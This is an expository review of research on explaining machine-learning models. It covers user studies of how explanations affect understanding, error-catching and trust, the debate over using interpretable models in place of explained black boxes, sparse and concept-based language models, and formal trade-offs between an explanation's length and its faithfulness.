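Experiments with users measure at least four outcomes: whether people can predict what the model will do, whether they catch its errors, whether they make better decisions, and whether they are satisfied. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and leave the others unchanged or make them worse, although researchers sometimes treat all four as a single property called interpretability.

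Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, studied how well people come to understand a system. They built a music recommender and played up to eight of its recommendations, accompanied by explanations on paper, to each of 17 people with no background in computer science. They varied how sound the explanations were (how true each part was) and how complete they were (how much of the system they covered). Faithfulness in the broad sense includes both.

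The recommender chose songs by a vote among 100 decision trees. The soundest explanations showed a sample of these trees, while the least sound replaced them with a single question about one feature of the song. The most complete explanations included a diagram of the whole process and a longer list of listeners with similar tastes. After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the system had picked it. Kulesza and colleagues counted correct and incorrect statements, including those in a final questionnaire, and converted the result to a score from 0 to 10.

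Three of the four highest scores, including the best at 8.4, came from people whose explanations were both highly sound and highly complete. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and a middling version to work best, but most people with the middling version scored near the bottom, as did people whose explanations were sound but incomplete. Sound explanations took more effort to follow. People who had them expressed doubts or asked for more detail an average of 7.0 times each, compared with 3.3 for the rest. An overview of the process seems to have made that effort worthwhile.

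None of the explanations prevented false inferences. Every participant assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, although they all had a sheet listing everything it used.

People with complete but unsound explanations thought they were well worth the effort of reading, but the three people who trusted the explanations least were also in this group. One of them couldn't see why loudness kept appearing on the sheets and nothing else did. People who understood the recommender better were also slightly less satisfied with its songs. With only four or five people in each group, these results are suggestive at best, but they count against the assumption that users always want the simplest explanation.

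### Catching the errors of a transparent model

A much larger study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), tested what happens when the explanation is the model itself. It comprised four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The two-feature formula started from a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Both formulas gave the same rounded predictions for almost every apartment, so any difference between the groups came from the presentation.

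In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the short formula were the best at predicting the model's estimates. But they followed those estimates no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. On ordinary apartments, people with a model made better estimates than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying the model's estimates.

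The researchers then presented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula greatly overprices. People who could see the formula, including how much it adds for each bathroom, corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The second experiment found the same result with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States.

In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people in the earlier experiments had been too busy with the formula to notice the odd apartment. So in the fourth experiment, with 800 people, they warned half the participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, once again, people who saw the formula did worse than those who didn't, but with it the two groups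 did about equally well. This fits the suspicion but doesn't prove it, since such a direct warning might hide other differences between the groups.

The formula is as faithful as an explanation can be. It made people better at predicting the model, but in three of the four experiments it also made them worse at catching a large error. In the first experiment, people who saw the short formula said they were slightly more confident in the model than people given a hidden eight-feature model, but their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions. The second experiment did not reproduce the difference in confidence.

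The participants were lay people working with a single kind of model, so experts might do better. The researchers, who were experts, did. They saw from the formula that it would overvalue bathrooms, and designed the three-bathroom apartment on that basis. The explanation helped them look for a weakness, though it hindered participants who were trying to price a home.

### Deciding with a language model's explanation

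A language model can write a fluent explanation for any answer, and most people who use AI now see such explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations (2026)* argues that researchers still mostly measure trust and reliance, and seldom check whether explanations help people make better decisions.

In the first study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either a text or a heat map. They could change their answer after each step. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when they saw the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61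 to 3.81 on a five-point scale when they saw the explanation.

A second study compared separate groups, with 100 people in total, on harder puzzles. The AI was right on six puzzles out of ten. People with no help solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and people with the AI's answer solved more than half. Adding an explanation to the answer made no significant difference.

In the third study, 80 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, and explanations helped them a great deal. People got 48.5% right when they saw only the AI's answers, 55.5% with explanations by human experts, and 72.5% with explanations by a language model. The AI alone got 60%. With explanations, people also corrected more of the AI's errors, 47.5% compared with 27.5%, though more than half still went uncorrected.

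A likely reason for the difference is that readers can check an argument about a text against the text, while they have trouble matching a description of a visual pattern to the picture. But Cohen and colleagues also used a newer model for the logic questions than for the puzzles, so its explanations may have been better.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who can't check an AI's answers themselves. High-school graduates each saw eight problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges, along with an AI's answers, four right and four wrong. They earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong. They were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, and each of the other four also saw one kind of explanation: the model's reasoning trace (the text it wrote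 on the way to its answer), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
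| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures are more favourable to traces than their conclusion. They conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides really help. But people who saw traces accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so they judged as well overall as people who saw arguments on both sides. The group that saw only answers did worst. Traces and one-sided arguments didn't help people reject wrong answers. Arguments on both sides may have, but each percentage for wrong answers rests on about 100 judgements, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

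The last column shows satisfaction, which Palod and colleagues measured by asking people whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterward, scored highest. The traces scored lowest, even though they were the only texts that came from the process that produced the answer.

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. They did better in the second case because most of the answers with unconvincing traces were wrong, not because unhelpful explanations are better. An unconvincing trace was a useful warning, but a convincing one offered little reassurance because wrong answers often came with convincing traces too.

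Other studies that Palod and colleagues review also found that explanations increase agreement in general. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether or not they were right. Links to sources and visible inconsistencies in the explanation made people rely less on wrong answers.

### Explanations that please

Those who put faithfulness first can reply that if we judge explanations by their effect on users, developers will tune them to please users, and pleasing explanations can mislead. Developers already train language models on people's ratings of their responses, and Palod and colleagues suspect that this is why the one-sided arguments were so popular.

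Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) show in *Arguments that Alter Minds* how easily such texts sway people, even on questions of common sense. They took 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday life and had a language model argue for and against a right and a wrong answer to each. They collected 3,000 ratings of the answers' plausibility on a scale from 1 to 5. An argument for a wrong answer raised its rating by almost half a point, and an argument against a right answer lowered its rating by more than a full point. An argument for a right answer also lowered its rating, by 0.26 points on questions about social situations and 0.44 on general ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is in doubt.

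Seeing arguments both for and against an answer made it harder for people to tell right answers from wrong ones on the social and general questions, whereas it seemed to help on the exam problems. Without any arguments, people rated the right answers to the social questions about 1.8 points higher than the wrong ones. With arguments on both sides, the gap shrank to 1.0. On the general questions, it shrank from 1.9 to 1.5. This may be because people already knew the answers to these common-sense questions and had little to gain from a debate.

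Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested deliberately misleading explanations. They gave 205 people 40 questions each, with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were right and thirty were wrong. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the reason for their rating. In about 65% of cases, the reason was the explanation. Average trust in those cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could be chance. When people relied on their own knowledge, they did much better, with averages of 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. People also trusted wrong answers less when the question was easy.

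Fan and colleagues had removed the least convincing explanations beforehand, so ordinary chatbot explanations may be less convincing. They also measured stated trust rather than decisions, and people's confidence in the apartment model was only weakly related to whether they followed it. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that users will detect a false explanation by reading it carefully.

None of this shows that a faithful explanation would have protected people. The misleading texts in both studies were arguments for answers the researchers had chosen, not accounts of how a model had reached a decision. More direct evidence comes from a study by Sharma and colleagues (2024). When people saw responses one at a time, they found those with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with genuine ones. We therefore can't use users' approval to judge whether an explanation is faithful.

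The reply works against anyone who measures success by users' satisfaction or trust. It is weaker against those who measure how well users decide, as long as the test includes some wrong answers from the model. Palod and colleagues' one-sided arguments were rated much more helpful than the alternatives, but people who saw them accepted more wrong answers than any other group. A developer who rewarded explanations for helping users catch errors would not have chosen these arguments.

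A test of decisions can still reward an unfaithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine highlights that land on punctuation whenever the model is wrong. These highlights would pass such a test, but they would not help an engineer repair the model.

Herrewijnen and colleagues agree with the faithfulness camp that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But they also suggest treating a language model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as reports of its reasoning. A doctor, for example, could ask for the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and then decide. These two positions are compatible only if we separate questions about the world from questions about the model. The doctor can check the arguments against the patient's symptoms and test results, so it doesn't matter whether the model used the same evidence. The refused loan applicant is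 asking about the bank's model and can't check the explanation this way. If the bank tells them to find a job when the model actually refused them for a past default, they will find a job, apply again and be refused again.

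## The view that the model should be its own explanation

An applicant who is refused a loan can't check the bank's explanation because they can't see the model. If the bank used the simple loan rule, it could print the rule on the refusal letter, and the applicant could read the model itself. Some researchers conclude that people should make important decisions with models they can read, instead of building an opaque model and then explaining it.

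Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known advocate of this view. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong for some inputs. If it matched the model on every input, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and its users can't tell which cases those are.

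Even an explanation that nearly always agrees with the model can be wrong about how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that this surrogate depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to approximate the scores of a model that doesn't use it. Rudin shows that the surrogate can't establish whether COMPAS depends on race, but doesn't prove that COMPAS ignores it.

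The claim that explanations must be wrong holds for surrogates that stand in for a whole model, but not for every explanation. For example, "The phone's brand never affects the decision" is exactly right about the loan model, though it leaves nearly everything out. Rudin's argument shows only that an opaque model has no substitute that is both simple and exact.

Rudin also points to practical problems with complicated models. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of them, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. The score also ignores how serious the current charge is, and some judges may not know this. Rudin compares COMPAS with a list of three rules that the CORELS algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18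 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. Their rates of correct and false predictions on the same data are similar to those of COMPAS.

Rudin considers two possible laws. The stricter one would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The stricter law would change little if interpretable models were usually less accurate than opaque ones.

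### Breiman's dilemma

The statistician Leo Breiman thought that simplicity and accuracy usually conflict, a problem he called the Occam dilemma. In a well-known 2001 paper, he wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". He contrasted models that statisticians design to represent how the data arose with algorithms designed only to predict well. One such algorithm is his own random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees and is far too complicated to read. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction.

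Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman's simple models were needlessly weak. They were linear formulas and trees from CART, a 1984 algorithm that builds a tree by rules of thumb instead of searching for the best one overall. Modern computers can find small, accurate trees within seconds or minutes. Rudin also counts generalised additive models as simple. These add up a separate curve for each feature, so a person can inspect one curve at a time. In a linear model of reoffending, the predicted risk has to change by the same amount for every year of age, while in an additive model it can fall and then level off.

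Breiman had already heard a version of this objection from Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac. In a comment on the 2001 paper, Hoadley wrote that all his models using 27 to 36 facts about each borrower had performed equally well on test data. His readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that the company's method was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm for problems where the outcome is partly random.

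### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin's argument relies on another of Breiman's ideas. He named the Rashomon effect after a film in which four people give entirely different accounts of the same crime. In the same way, many different models can fit one dataset about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ },

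where F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is the average error of model f on the training data, f* is the best model in the class, and θ is the extra error we are willing to accept. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs to this set.

If the set of good models is large, it is likely to contain a simple one. Suppose there are 100,000 models, of which 1,000 are good and 526 are simple. If the simple models are a random selection from all 100,000, the probability that at least one of them is good is over 99%.

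Real classes of simple models aren't selected at random, so Semenova and colleagues prove a theorem that relies on three conditions instead. Similar models must have similar errors. Every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model within some distance δ. The set must also be large enough to include a simple model that is near a good one. The theorem then guarantees at least as many good simple models as there are separate balls of radius δ that fit in the set.

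Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of these conditions are hard to verify in practice. They suggest an indirect test. If several very different algorithms perform about equally well on the same data, the Rashomon set may be large, and it is worth searching for a readable model. The search can be very hard computationally, although CORELS found its best list for Broward County in under a minute. In the theorem, a "simple" model is one from a more restricted class. That includes a scoring system with a few whole-number weights, which people can read, but also a polynomial of somewhat lower degree, which may be no easier to read than the original.

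According to Rudin, large Rashomon sets come from noise, meaning that people with identical records can have different outcomes. The loan example shows one way that noise helps simple models. Suppose borrowers repay when the full loan rule would approve them and default when it wouldn't, except that a random fraction ρ do the opposite. The full rule is then wrong about a fraction ρ of borrowers. The short rule, "approve anyone with no past default", differs from it on one of the eight combinations of facts. If all eight are equally common, the short rule's extra error is

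(1 − ρ)/8 − ρ/8 = (1 − 2ρ)/8.

With no noise, the short rule is 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the full rule. The gap falls to 5 points if 30% of borrowers do the opposite of what the full rule predicts, and to 2.5 points if 40% do. An analyst willing to accept 5 points of extra error would therefore include the short rule in the Rashomon set at either noise level, but not without noise. All the extra errors fall on applicants with a clean record but neither a job nor savings. At 30% noise, the short rule is wrong about 70% of them, so a small drop in average accuracy can be a large drop for one group.

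Image and language tasks have little noise of this kind. A photograph of a chair, for example, will always show a chair. Rudin accepts that complicated neural networks dominate these tasks, and the Rashomon argument gives us less reason to expect a simple model to match them there.

A large Rashomon set also makes it harder to learn about the world from any one model, because equally good models may rank the features differently. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) introduces Rashomon sets that combine several classes of model, and the importance of a feature can differ substantially between classes.

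### The cost on tables and images

Much of Rudin's evidence comes from tables of data with meaningful columns. From 2007, Rudin's team worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York's electrical grid, using repair tickets and records dating back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But because the engineers could read the simpler models, they could point out mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset would not show this benefit.

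In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues instead entered a fully interpretable additive model, which won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the opaque ones, and cites later experiments on newer FICO data that gave a similar result.

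These examples show that accuracy doesn't always require an opaque model, but many come from Rudin's own projects, and she chose to work on noisy problems. They also predate the tabular foundation models of 2025 and 2026, networks trained on many tables and then applied to new ones. A scorecard that matched the neural networks of 2018 might not match these newer models.

More recent work does find a trade-off between readability and accuracy. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) examines hybrid models, which handle some cases with readable rules and pass the rest to an opaque model. Accuracy is typically lower when the rules handle a larger share of the cases. Another kind of readable model, such as an additive model, might do better than a list of rules on the same data. But the finding suggests that a bank could use rules for most applicants with little loss of accuracy,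 and lose more by using them for everyone.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proposes another way to avoid the trade-off. Its method uses a language model to produce explanations that guide the predictions, and accuracy improves. Because the explanation is part of how the system reaches its answer, a more faithful explanation can also improve the answer.

For images, Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species, and those similarities are the explanation. They are more informative than a heat map. In one of Rudin's examples, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on a photograph of a dog. Rudin reports that the bird networks are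 approximately as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. However, only the last step is readable, because the layers that determine which parts count as similar are as opaque as those in an ordinary network.

### Language models made mostly of zeros

Nobody knows how to write a good language model as a short list of rules. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead tried to make the connections inside a network easier to follow. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, with most of the weights set to zero. The weights set the strength of the connections, so each neuron has only a few connections to trace.

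The researchers trained the models on Python code. After each training step, they kept the weights with the largest magnitudes in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with an ordinary dense network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of text in code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything outside it at its average value. They counted each circuit's edges, the nonzero weights that connect its parts, and took the geometric mean over the 20 tasks. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted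 code equally well.

A person can read the smallest of these circuits in full. The one for quotation marks has nine edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another detects which kind it is, and an attention head carries this information to the end of the text. Another circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average, and the full model did close long nested lists incorrectly, as did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the researchers used it to predict a failure that they had not used to find the circuit.

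Sparsity greatly reduces a model's capability. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A wider network with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both counts, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes both scale and computing requirements as obstacles. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the need to train new models a downside, which the team accepted because the approach makes the circuits so clean.

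Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain existing ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal signals. When they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon. This method could be useful, but it gives up the main advantage of a readable model, because the sparse model becomes a separate explanation of an opaque one and researchers have to test whether it is faithful.

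The same question arises within a sparse model, because a circuit is only part of the network. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the circuits don't reflect the model's "true computations". The search for a small circuit rewards any set of parts that performs the task correctly, even if the full network does it another way. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing parts at their average value is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

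In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined single weights without choosing a task first. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. To pass, a rule had to cover no more than half the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only elsewhere had to undo at most 25%.

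In one of OpenAI's sparse models, 15.0% of the nonzero weights had a short description that passed reliably on new text. In a pair of models with the same architecture, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description that passes reliably.

The company Guide Labs reports a much smaller loss of performance with a different design. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built Steerling-8B, a language model with a layer of human-understandable concepts just before its output. They drew up a library of over 33,000 concepts for this layer. The score for each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts and an unnamed remainder. In experiments covering a thousandfold range of computing power, adding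 the layer reduced performance only slightly, and the loss did not grow as computing power increased. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

That 10% gap reflects both the concept layer and less training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of making the model interpretable. Steerling-8B is also readable in a more limited sense than a sparse circuit. We can see which concepts contributed to a word, but an ordinary transformer with dense weights computes how strongly each concept applies.

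### Faithful explanations of inaccurate models

A model can be readable and still be wrong about the world. Symbolic regression, for example, searches for a formula that fits a table of data. The formula is explicit, but it may fit badly, and people who know little mathematics may need help to understand it. *Evolving Explanations* (Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler, 2026) tested whether a language model could explain such formulas faithfully in words.

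One copy of Llama 3 8B, a small language model, described the formula. A second copy read only the description and tried to reconstruct the formula. If the original and reconstructed formulas gave nearly the same results on 200 random inputs, the description passed. Otherwise the first copy wrote a more detailed description, up to a full account of every term. The researchers did this 50 times for each of five datasets.

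The table compares how often the explanations passed with how well the formulas fitted the data. R squared is the share of the variation in the data that a formula accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Dataset | R squared of the formulas | Runs with a faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic trigonometric | 0.12–0.30 | 90% |
| Diabetes | 0.40–0.45 | 80% |
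| Friedman #1 | 0.70–0.79 | 62% |
| Synthetic polynomial | 0.990 | 88% |
| Friedman #2 | 0.997 | 100% |

The trigonometric formulas fitted the data worst, yet 90% of the runs produced a faithful explanation of them. The Friedman #1 formulas fitted much better but had the lowest success rate. How well a formula fits the data therefore doesn't determine whether its explanation is faithful.

The trigonometric result probably looks slightly better than it should. The test allowed a mismatch of 2% of the standard deviation of the outcomes. A formula with an R squared of 0.12 typically varies only about a third as much as the outcomes do, so the same tolerance is easier to meet.

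Accuracy can still go together with other good properties of explanations. In *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, Liu and Udell (2020) lowered the accuracy of models on 25 datasets by training them on less data. The more accurate models gave more consistent feature rankings when retrained. At high accuracy, logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, gave the most consistent overall rankings. But Liu and Udell compared rankings with one another, so their result doesn't show whether any ranking was faithful to its own model.

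Both kinds of error harm a scientist who wants to learn about the world. If the formula is poor, a faithful explanation describes a law that doesn't hold. If the formula is good but the explanation is unfaithful, the scientist may believe in a natural pattern that is in neither the model nor the data. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, therefore recommend maximising both kinds of accuracy. When either is low, they advise checking the interpretation by other means, such as a new experiment.

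High scores on both don't guarantee the right conclusion. The formula for Friedman #2 multiplies two inputs. It fits almost perfectly, and its explanation was faithful in every run, but the rule that generated the data also uses two other inputs. A scientist who relied on the formula would wrongly conclude that those two inputs have no effect.

An auditor wants to learn about the model, so the audit isn't spoiled by the model's mistakes about the world, but it is spoiled by an unfaithful explanation. Such an explanation could hide a bias in the model or lead the auditor to accuse the bank of a bias its model doesn't have.

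### Readable in form but too large to read

A model can belong to a readable class and still be too large for anyone to understand. A person can follow one branch of a decision tree, but not a whole tree with 50,000 branches or a formula with thousands of terms. Rudin cites an estimate that people can handle only about seven items at once, give or take two.

Rudin replies that even a large model can give each person a short explanation. Suppose a bank refuses a loan whenever at least one of several hundred conditions applies. A refused applicant needs to see only one condition that applies to them, because that condition alone is enough for a refusal. The small loan model has two such conditions: a past default, and having neither a job nor savings.

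This works well for justifying a refusal, the case Rudin has in mind, but less well for other purposes. An applicant with a past default, no job and no savings meets both conditions. If the bank mentions only the default, the applicant won't learn that they also need a job or savings. To explain an approval, the bank would have to show that none of its several hundred conditions applies, and an auditor looking for discrimination would have to read them all. A short model isn't always enough either. In the apartment experiments, people who saw a two-feature formula were often worse at noticing its largest error.

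Size is a more serious problem for language models. In reply to Leo Gao's forum post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involves far more than a few neurons. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large and suggest using AI to interpret them. They also accept that capable models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

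If an AI system reads a huge circuit and summarises it for us, we again depend on a separate explanation that may be wrong. Sparse wiring would still help, because a person who doubted part of the summary could check it by tracing a few connections, instead of the thousands they might have to trace in a dense network.

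## Whether an explanation can be both short and faithful

Some people care most that an explanation is faithful to the model, and others that a user can hold it in mind. These aims conflict only if shortening an explanation makes it less accurate, so we need to know how much accuracy a short explanation must lose.

We can work this out exactly for the loan model, which approves anyone who has no past default and has a job or savings. If all eight combinations of these facts are equally common, the best rules of each length perform as follows.

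| Conditions | A best rule of that length | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refuse everyone | 62.5% |
| 1 | Approve anyone with no past default | 87.5% |
| 2 | Approve anyone with no past default and a job | 87.5% |
| 3 | Approve anyone with no past default and a job or savings | 100% |

These figures form a curve of fidelity against length. The curve can't fall, because a longer rule can always repeat a shorter one, but it can stay flat. The one-condition rule wrongly approves the applicant who has a clean record but neither a job nor savings. Adding "and a job" corrects that mistake but wrongly refuses the applicant who has a clean record and savings but no job. Someone who added one condition at a time and stopped when the rule no longer improved would never find the exact rule.

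The curve also depends on who applies. If only 1% of applicants have a clean record but no job or savings, the one-condition rule matches the model's decision for the other 99%.

### Measuring complexity

Subhash and colleagues collected formulas for an explanation's complexity, most of which measure its size. For if-then rules, researchers count the rules, the conditions, or the distinct concepts a reader has to know. For feature attributions, they count the nonzero scores or use a substitute that is easier to compute with.

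*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) measures an explanation's complexity by adding up the absolute values of its scores. This can be misleading. The loan model's Shapley scores of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 add up to 1, and so do the scores in an explanation that gives all the credit to "no default". The two explanations therefore get the same complexity, although the first names three features and the second names one.

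Bhatt and colleagues instead measure complexity as the entropy −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total score. The entropy is 0.87 for the Shapley scores and 0 for the single feature. Subhash and colleagues warn that this formula may not match how people think of complexity.

For images, some researchers equate low complexity with a clean-looking heat map. By that standard, Guided Backpropagation is simpler than the plain gradient. But its maps stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers nearest the output, so a map may look clean because it omits what those layers learned.

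### Choosing a point on the curve

Explanation methods differ in what they let the user fix. LIME, which explains one case with a small surrogate model, chooses the explanation

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ].

Here f is the model, G is a family of simple models, and L measures how poorly g approximates f near the case x. The weights πₓ make nearby cases count more, and Ω penalizes complexity.

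We can apply the same idea to the loan rules by giving each rule a penalty equal to its infidelity, measured as the share of disagreements, plus λ for each condition. The penalty is then 3λ for the full rule, 1/8 + λ for the one-condition rule, and 3/8 for refusing everyone. The full rule has the lowest penalty if λ is below 1/16, the one-condition rule if λ is between 1/16 and 1/4, and refusing everyone if λ is above 1/4. No value of λ gives a two-condition rule the lowest penalty. However, λ sets how much extra disagreement is acceptable in exchange for removing one condition, and few users would know what value they want.

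Ribeiro and colleagues avoid this problem by setting a hard limit on the number of features. The penalty is zero for up to K features and infinite for any more, so the user sets the maximum length and LIME searches for the most faithful explanation within it. They suggest that K could be as large as the user can handle. The user can't control how faithful the result is, but LIME can estimate and report it.

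We can instead set a tolerance for the error and find how few features meet it. Effective complexity, a measure that Subhash and colleagues take from Nguyen and Martínez, is the smallest number of top-scoring features we must hold constant to keep the expected error below this tolerance when the other features vary at random. The approved applicant has a clean record, a job and savings. If we hold only the clean record constant, the model refuses one of the four combinations of job and savings, so the expected error is 1/4. If we also hold the job constant, the error is 0. The effective complexity is 1 at a tolerance of 30% and 2 at a tolerance of 20%. Two features are enough, even though the full rule has three conditions, because the explanation has to cover only this applicant.

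Tadesse and colleagues let the user assign a weight to each property, such as faithfulness or complexity, and then compute the scores that give the best weighted total of those properties. For an audit, they would put faithfulness ahead of brevity, so that an inspector can catch even small breaches of the rules.

### The price of a complete explanation

Adjusting these settings moves an explanation along the curve but can't change the curve itself. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, May 2026) studies the end of the curve where the explanation is completely faithful, meaning that a fixed computer program can read it and calculate, to any precision, the probability the model gives to each possible output.

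They measure the model's performance by its perplexity, 1/Q(y | x), where Q(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the correct output y for the input x. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives the correct output a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8 and a log perplexity of 3 bits.

They measure the complexity of the environment (the task the model faces) by Kolmogorov complexity. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. The string "01" repeated a million times has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. Most strings of that length have no pattern, so no program much shorter than the string can print them. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant.

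The proof builds a program out of the explanation:

1. Start with a completely faithful explanation of what the model does on input x. A computer can use it to calculate the probability of every output.
2. Use these probabilities to give each output a code, with shorter codes for likelier outputs. A standard method gives y a code of about −log Q(y | x) bits, which is the log perplexity.
3. Join a fixed decoding program, the explanation and the code for y. Together they form a program that produces y from x.
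4. The shortest program for y can't be longer than this one. So the log perplexity plus the length of the explanation must be at least C(y | x), apart from a constant and a small logarithmic term.

Averaging over the inputs and correct outputs in the environment gives

E[ −log Q(Y | X) ] + E[ ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1) ] ≥ E[ C(Y | X) ] + c,

where ℓ is the length of the explanation in bits and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model. Suppose the correct outputs have an average complexity of 10,000 bits and the model's log perplexity averages 2,000 bits. Ignoring the constant, the explanation must average about 8,000 bits, or a little over 1,100 characters at 7 bits each. If the model were worse, with a log perplexity of 9,000 bits, the minimum would fall to about 1,000 bits.

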